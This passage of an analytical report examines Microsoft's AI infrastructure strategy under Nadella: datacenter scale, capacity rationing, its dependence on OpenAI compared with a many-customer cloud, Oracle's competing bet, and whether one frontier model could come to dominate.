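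Counting joined sites as one system changes the comparison. In the spring, Epoch AI estimated that the Wisconsin building had about 450,000 H100 equivalents, which would give the two Fairwater campuses about 1.2 million together. Microsoft president Brad Smith said in June that Wisconsin was home to the world's most powerful supercomputer. On Epoch AI's estimates, the Wisconsin building alone was less powerful than the Atlanta campus, so his claim could be true only of the combined system.

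Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin as the largest planned site, at about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Nadella objects to putting everything in one place, but not to very large sites. He told Stratechery that a cloud company can't build "10 gigawatts in Texas" and stop there, yet Epoch AI's June data include a Microsoft expansion in Abilene, Texas, that could reach 1.5 million H100 equivalents in late 2027.

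### What this implies for bets on scaling

Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel in November that Microsoft should budget research computing for larger training runs like any other R&D, and let it grow by perhaps a factor of ten over a fixed period. All other computing should follow demand, and Microsoft should build ahead of demand only when it has a credible forecast.

Tenfold growth would soon outgrow a research budget, even though the rule sounds cautious. Suppose research takes a tenth of the fleet's computing and grows tenfold every two years, while the rest triples. Research's share would be 27% after two years and 55% after four. By then research would be the main use of the fleet, and Microsoft would be making a very large bet on scaling, however it classified the spending. Fungibility limits the possible loss, because Microsoft can use a research cluster for inference if a training run disappoints.

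One huge site is the best asset if the strongest models come from the largest pretraining runs, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, and those runs are hard to split efficiently between campuses. If they split well, a company can link several large sites and build wherever it finds power. A shared fleet is most advantageous if most computing goes to inference and the smaller jobs that follow pretraining.

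Splitting runs across sites is still mostly a plan. Microsoft designed Fairwater for it, but didn't mention a run that used both campuses in its June announcement about Wisconsin. It's also unclear whether every developer will need to split runs. Russinovich said that training now takes "not one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". But Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, when the biggest planned campuses were heading for 5 million. On those numbers, a company that owned one of the biggest campuses could do the largest run there alone.

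The evidence that inference is growing is better, though much of it comes from Nadella. He told Stratechery that Microsoft's need for inference computing "has exploded", in GitHub and in its office software. The shortage of capacity is consistent with that. Training has also become more varied. Alongside pretraining, Microsoft now lists fine-tuning, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The model has to produce a great many trial answers, and that part of the work resembles inference and is easier to spread out.

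None of this shows that larger pretraining runs have stopped producing better models. The record for computing capacity at a single site kept rising through 2026, and Epoch AI lists sites with more than 3 million H100 equivalents for around the start of 2028. This construction is evidence of what developers expect from larger runs, though they may be building partly for inference. It does not measure how much a larger run improves a model.

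The giant sites have also proved less specialised than Nadella's warnings imply. Epoch AI lists the AI developer Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first large cluster, and SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Tenants are easy to find in a shortage, so this doesn't prove that such sites would hold their value in a glut. But it suggests that a dense campus that can also serve users is a safer investment than he makes it sound.

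Nadella's argument is therefore compatible with aggressive scaling, which Microsoft is pursuing. The argument is weakest over the next year or so. If the largest single training run decides who leads in 2027, Microsoft will need either its Atlanta and Wisconsin datacenters to work as one machine or the new capacity in Abilene to arrive on time.

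## Many customers instead of one, and competition at the frontier

A handful of labs run the largest training jobs, and Nadella wanted to limit how much of Microsoft's business came from renting machines to them. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that being "a hoster for one company" was not a business, and that a cloud provider in that position "should be vertically integrated" with its customer.

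### The business Microsoft turns away

Nadella has defended this refusal since 2024, but his reasons have changed. On the October 2024 call, he saw "a huge adverse selection problem" in technology firms spending venture capital on accelerators (Microsoft, 2024). Adverse selection means that the customers most eager to buy are the ones a seller should least want. A start-up that relies on investors' money can pay only while they keep funding it.

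By late 2025, Nadella was more concerned that labs as large as OpenAI would eventually leave, and he said he was planning for the next 50 years instead of the next five. He told analysts in October that he felt better the day after each refusal, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

In June 2026, Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft could easily raise its short-term revenue by renting raw accelerators to "neolabs", the newest AI developers. He called this "easy money" and said he would have liked to take on more neolabs as customers, but Microsoft needed its scarce capacity for its existing business customers.

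The scarcity argument will no longer apply when the shortage ends. The worry about investors' money would become more serious in a bust, when start-ups struggle to raise funds. The argument about labs leaving applies in both boom and bust, but it is weaker for chips than for buildings. In January 2026, Hood said that Microsoft's accelerator contracts with some of its largest customers covered the chips' entire useful life (Microsoft, 2026). If one of these customers leaves when its contract ends, Microsoft will need a new use for the building and power connection, but the chips will already be paid for.

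Nadella's other argument is that storage, databases and similar services earn much of the margin. How much this matters depends on how full the fleet is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cluster costs 6.5 a year to run and a lab will rent all of it for 10, for a gross profit of 3.5. If Microsoft instead sells the same machines to many customers, each 10 of accelerator revenue brings in another 4 from other services, which cost 1.2 to provide. The gross profit on a full cluster is then 6.3. But if customers use only a fraction u of the cluster, the profit is 12.8u − 6.5, which is less than the 3.5 from renting to the lab whenever u is below about 78%.

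On these numbers, Nadella's choice is clearly better in a shortage, when machines are full, but the single tenant is better in a glut as long as it keeps paying.

### Oracle's bet

The 35% in that example is Dylan Patel's figure for Oracle's gross margin. In the November 2025 interview, he told Nadella that Oracle had been a fifth of Microsoft's size and would be larger by the end of 2027. He accepted that Oracle's returns on capital were lower, but said Microsoft had still created a new hyperscaler by declining the work and giving up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing. He asked why Microsoft couldn't have done both.

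Nadella wished Oracle well and said Microsoft itself bought capacity from Oracle. He didn't dispute the margin, but said that hosting one model company meant contracts with a "limited time horizon", and that a few years of gross profit was a poor reason to chase them. He said Microsoft should look for business it was unusually well placed to win.

Oracle's campus in Abilene has since become one of the world's largest AI sites. Dylan Patel's forecast about total size now looks much less likely to come true, because Microsoft has grown faster than he expected. If Microsoft keeps adding about a gigawatt a quarter to its reported 12 GW, it will have roughly 17 GW at the end of 2027, and Oracle would have to exceed that for the forecast to come true.

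Size alone can't show whether Oracle made a good investment. A host with one dominant tenant needs years of rent to recover the cost of a campus, and Abilene is still new. Nadella's objection was about what happens when such contracts end, so 2026 is too early to test it.

### How much of Microsoft's business is OpenAI?

In October 2025, the same month Nadella told analysts that it felt good to say no, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion in November. Microsoft's contracted backlog rose from $392 billion at the end of September to $625 billion at the end of December, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the December total.

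When an analyst asked about this in January, Hood pointed instead to the other 55% of the backlog, about $350 billion. She said it was larger and more diversified than most competitors' entire backlogs and had grown 28% in a year.

Later growth rates allow an estimate of how OpenAI's share has changed. Hood's January figures imply that OpenAI accounted for about $30 billion of the backlog at the end of 2024. The total grew 84% in the year to June 2026, from about $368 billion to $678 billion. If OpenAI's part was still $30 billion in June 2025, other customers accounted for $338 billion. Microsoft reported that the backlog without OpenAI grew 25% over the year, to about $423 billion on this estimate, which leaves $255 billion, or 38% of the total, for OpenAI. If none of the June 2025 backlog came from OpenAI, its share in June 2026 would still be 32%.

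Revenue has moved the other way. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion between July and September 2026, including revenue-sharing payments, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and devices, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026).

| Measure | OpenAI | Microsoft total | OpenAI's share |
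|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog, end of December 2025 | about $281bn | $625bn | 45% |
| Backlog, end of June 2026 | about $255bn (estimate) | $678bn | 38% (estimate) |
| Revenue, year to June 2026 | $24.1bn | $331bn | 7% |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10bn | $92.3bn | 11% |

These trends are consistent because a backlog turns into revenue as the customer uses what it has signed for. At $40 billion a year, OpenAI would take about six years to use the $255 billion it has signed for. It already accounts for a good deal of Microsoft's growth. Microsoft's revenue rose by nearly $15 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. If OpenAI paid no more in the earlier quarter than its average for that fiscal year, it contributed at least $4 billion of the increase.

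Microsoft as a whole has many customers, but its AI business still depends heavily on OpenAI. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier labs, but that total includes office software. Corden (2026) reports an analysis of AI revenue alone, which found that "around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends entirely on OpenAI.

Nadella's refusal reduced that dependence. dasTECHNO puts Azure's September-quarter revenue at $33.2 billion, so OpenAI accounted for at most 30% of it. SemiAnalysis had expected OpenAI's share to be nearly half if Microsoft kept the largest contracts.

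A fungible fleet should also limit the damage if OpenAI can't pay, since Microsoft could rent the machines to someone else. This works while other customers are waiting for capacity, but OpenAI is most likely to fail in a general AI bust, when fewer customers would be waiting and other labs would be giving up machines too. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. The debt equals a little over two months of payments at the current rate, so it is more a sign of growth than of distress.

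### Who gets the scarce machines

Microsoft has too little capacity for everyone, so it has to choose between Azure customers, its own products and its own research. Hood said on the January 2026 call that Microsoft first meets demand for its own applications, such as the Copilot assistants in its office software and GitHub. It then provides for research and product development, and Azure gets the rest.

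Azure grew 39% in the last quarter of 2025, and Microsoft's shares fell after the announcement. Hood said growth would have been "over 40" if Azure had received all the accelerators that had come online in the previous two quarters. Each percentage point of Azure's growth was worth a little under $200 million that quarter, so even a few more points would have been a small sum for Microsoft. Nadella defended splitting the accelerators between Azure and products such as Copilot, arguing that a Copilot customer also brings in profit for many years and that Microsoft should maximise the combined value of its businesses.

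This policy makes Microsoft a competitor of the companies it supplies. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Nadella for Stratechery, said a customer might complain, "I'm competing against my supplier". Nadella answered that Microsoft had turned the neolabs away partly because it did not want to disappoint its business customers. Stanciuc reports that a month later Microsoft executives told Business Insider that Copilot still took priority over Azure customers, even as Microsoft raised its cloud sales quotas by 30%.

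Azure's overall growth still rose, to 43% in the second quarter of 2026 and 48% in the third. But fungibility has a drawback, evident in the complaint, that Nadella rarely mentions. The more easily Microsoft can move machines between uses, the more easily it can give the next batch to Copilot. This is a problem for companies that buy Azure capacity as they grow, but not for a lab with a dedicated cluster under a long contract.

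The rationing also supports Dylan Patel's objection that Microsoft could have built more capacity and used it itself. If Azure got only what Microsoft's own products and researchers left over, the company could have used a good part of the extra capacity without renting any to OpenAI.

### Will one model win?

Building a cloud for many customers is safer if many models survive. Nadella compares models to databases, where companies buy several kinds for different purposes. He also expects there will always be a fairly capable open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its trained parameters for others to run. That would limit what the labs can charge.

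He goes further and suggests that the leading lab may suffer a "winner's curse", a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize. In Nadella's version, a lab pays for a breakthrough and is then "one copy away" from having to compete with a cheap equivalent. The profit goes to whoever has the customers' data and the scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and context). Such a company could train an open model further on what its customers do.

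Dylan Patel replied that the labs' profits were moving in the opposite direction. Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from well below 40% to above 60% during 2025, despite more competitors and more open models from China.

Suppose a task costs c to run on either an open model or a lab's model, but customers value the lab's answer by v more. The lab can then charge at most c + v, so its gross margin can't exceed v/(c + v). A margin of 40% requires v to be at least two thirds of c, and a margin of 60% requires at least one and a half times c. On these assumptions, the premium that customers were paying for Anthropic's models, relative to cost, more than doubled within a year. The margin may instead have risen because Anthropic learned to run its models more cheaply than others could run open ones. In either case, open models were not yet holding its margin down.

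The gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business fell from 71% in the third quarter of 2024 to 65% in the second quarter of 2026, which Microsoft attributes largely to AI infrastructure and heavier use of AI products. Profit from databases and storage has not made up for the decline so far, though a company building ahead of growing demand would see some decline anyway.

By Dylan Patel's figures, the market for coding assistants grew from about $500 million a year, nearly all of it GitHub Copilot, to between $5 billion and $6 billion at the end of 2025. Microsoft's share fell below a quarter, but its revenue roughly doubled. Nadella said he would rather have a modest share of a huge market, and that Microsoft had "no birthright" to more. Much of the new revenue went to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so the companies that made the models were also succeeding with the scaffolding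 built around them.

#### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has tried to prove Nadella's point with its MAI models, named after the Microsoft AI division. In November 2025 its latest text model ranked 36th on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers from unnamed models. By July 2026 Microsoft had announced more than a dozen new models, including its first reasoning model. Nadella told analysts that a small model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at much lower cost. Other MAI models had cut accelerator costs by as much as 84% in PowerPoint and 89% in Microsoft's business software.

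These results are good evidence that cheap models can take over routine work, but weaker evidence about the frontier, because a model that matches GPT-5.6 on common tasks may not match it on hard ones. Microsoft continues to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic for those harder tasks. Nadella also said that a security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, outperformed Anthropic's much larger Mythos at half the cost, but only when combined with Microsoft's own software. That result supports his view of scaffolding more than it shows that the models are equal.

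Microsoft is also unusual in having rights to OpenAI's technology, which last until 2032. Nadella told Stratechery that some of Microsoft's performance gains came from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A competitor without such a contract would find the leading lab's work harder to copy.

#### A model that learns from every job

Dwarkesh Patel raised a more serious possibility. People become valuable by learning on the job, and he expects models will eventually do the same. Copies of one model could then work throughout the economy and pool what they learn, which no group of employees can do. The improved model would win more work and learn from that too. Microsoft could no longer swap it for a rival, because the rival would lack that experience.

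Nadella agreed that if a single model were the most widely deployed, saw all the data and learned continuously, "that's game set match". But he said this was not happening, because businesses were using more models over time, and he doubted that one model could gain such a lead in every field, country and type of customer at once.

The number of Microsoft customers building with models from more than one provider rose fivefold between January and July 2026, which gives Nadella's case some support. But customers' current behavior can't settle an argument about a capability that Dwarkesh Patel expects to arrive later.

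The loop he describes also requires the lab to see what its copies have learned, and Microsoft is trying to prevent that. Nadella told analysts in July that companies should keep the model's memory, context and tools in separate software, so that they can replace the model and keep the knowledge. This would work if a company's own records were the most useful thing to learn from. If experience from thousands of other companies were more useful, a firm that kept its records private would fall behind competitors that shared theirs. Many firms would then hand over their data, and the advantage would go to the lab with the most users.

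### What this means for competing labs

Clouds that rent to many labs should make the frontier more competitive. A new lab can start training without first raising money for a power connection and a datacenter, and an established lab can move to another cloud if its supplier treats it badly. OpenAI did this when it took work to Oracle.

If labs have to own their capacity, fewer companies can afford to compete. Those that can would no longer have to wait while a cloud provider serves its own products first. A lab that owns capacity can still rent some of it to rivals. SpaceXAI develops its own models and rents machines to Anthropic, which helps Anthropic grow but leaves it dependent on a competitor for part of its computing.

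Microsoft is in a similar position because it hosts OpenAI and Anthropic while developing MAI. It also holds stakes in both companies and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. Those stakes give it a reason to keep the two labs well supplied, but no comparable reason to help a newcomer that might overtake them.

Nadella's policy of serving many customers therefore does less for competition between labs than it might seem to. Most of those customers are ordinary businesses that use existing models, and Microsoft has protected their supply during the shortage by turning new labs away. Those labs must get capacity from Oracle, neoclouds or rivals with spare machines, or find the money to build their own.
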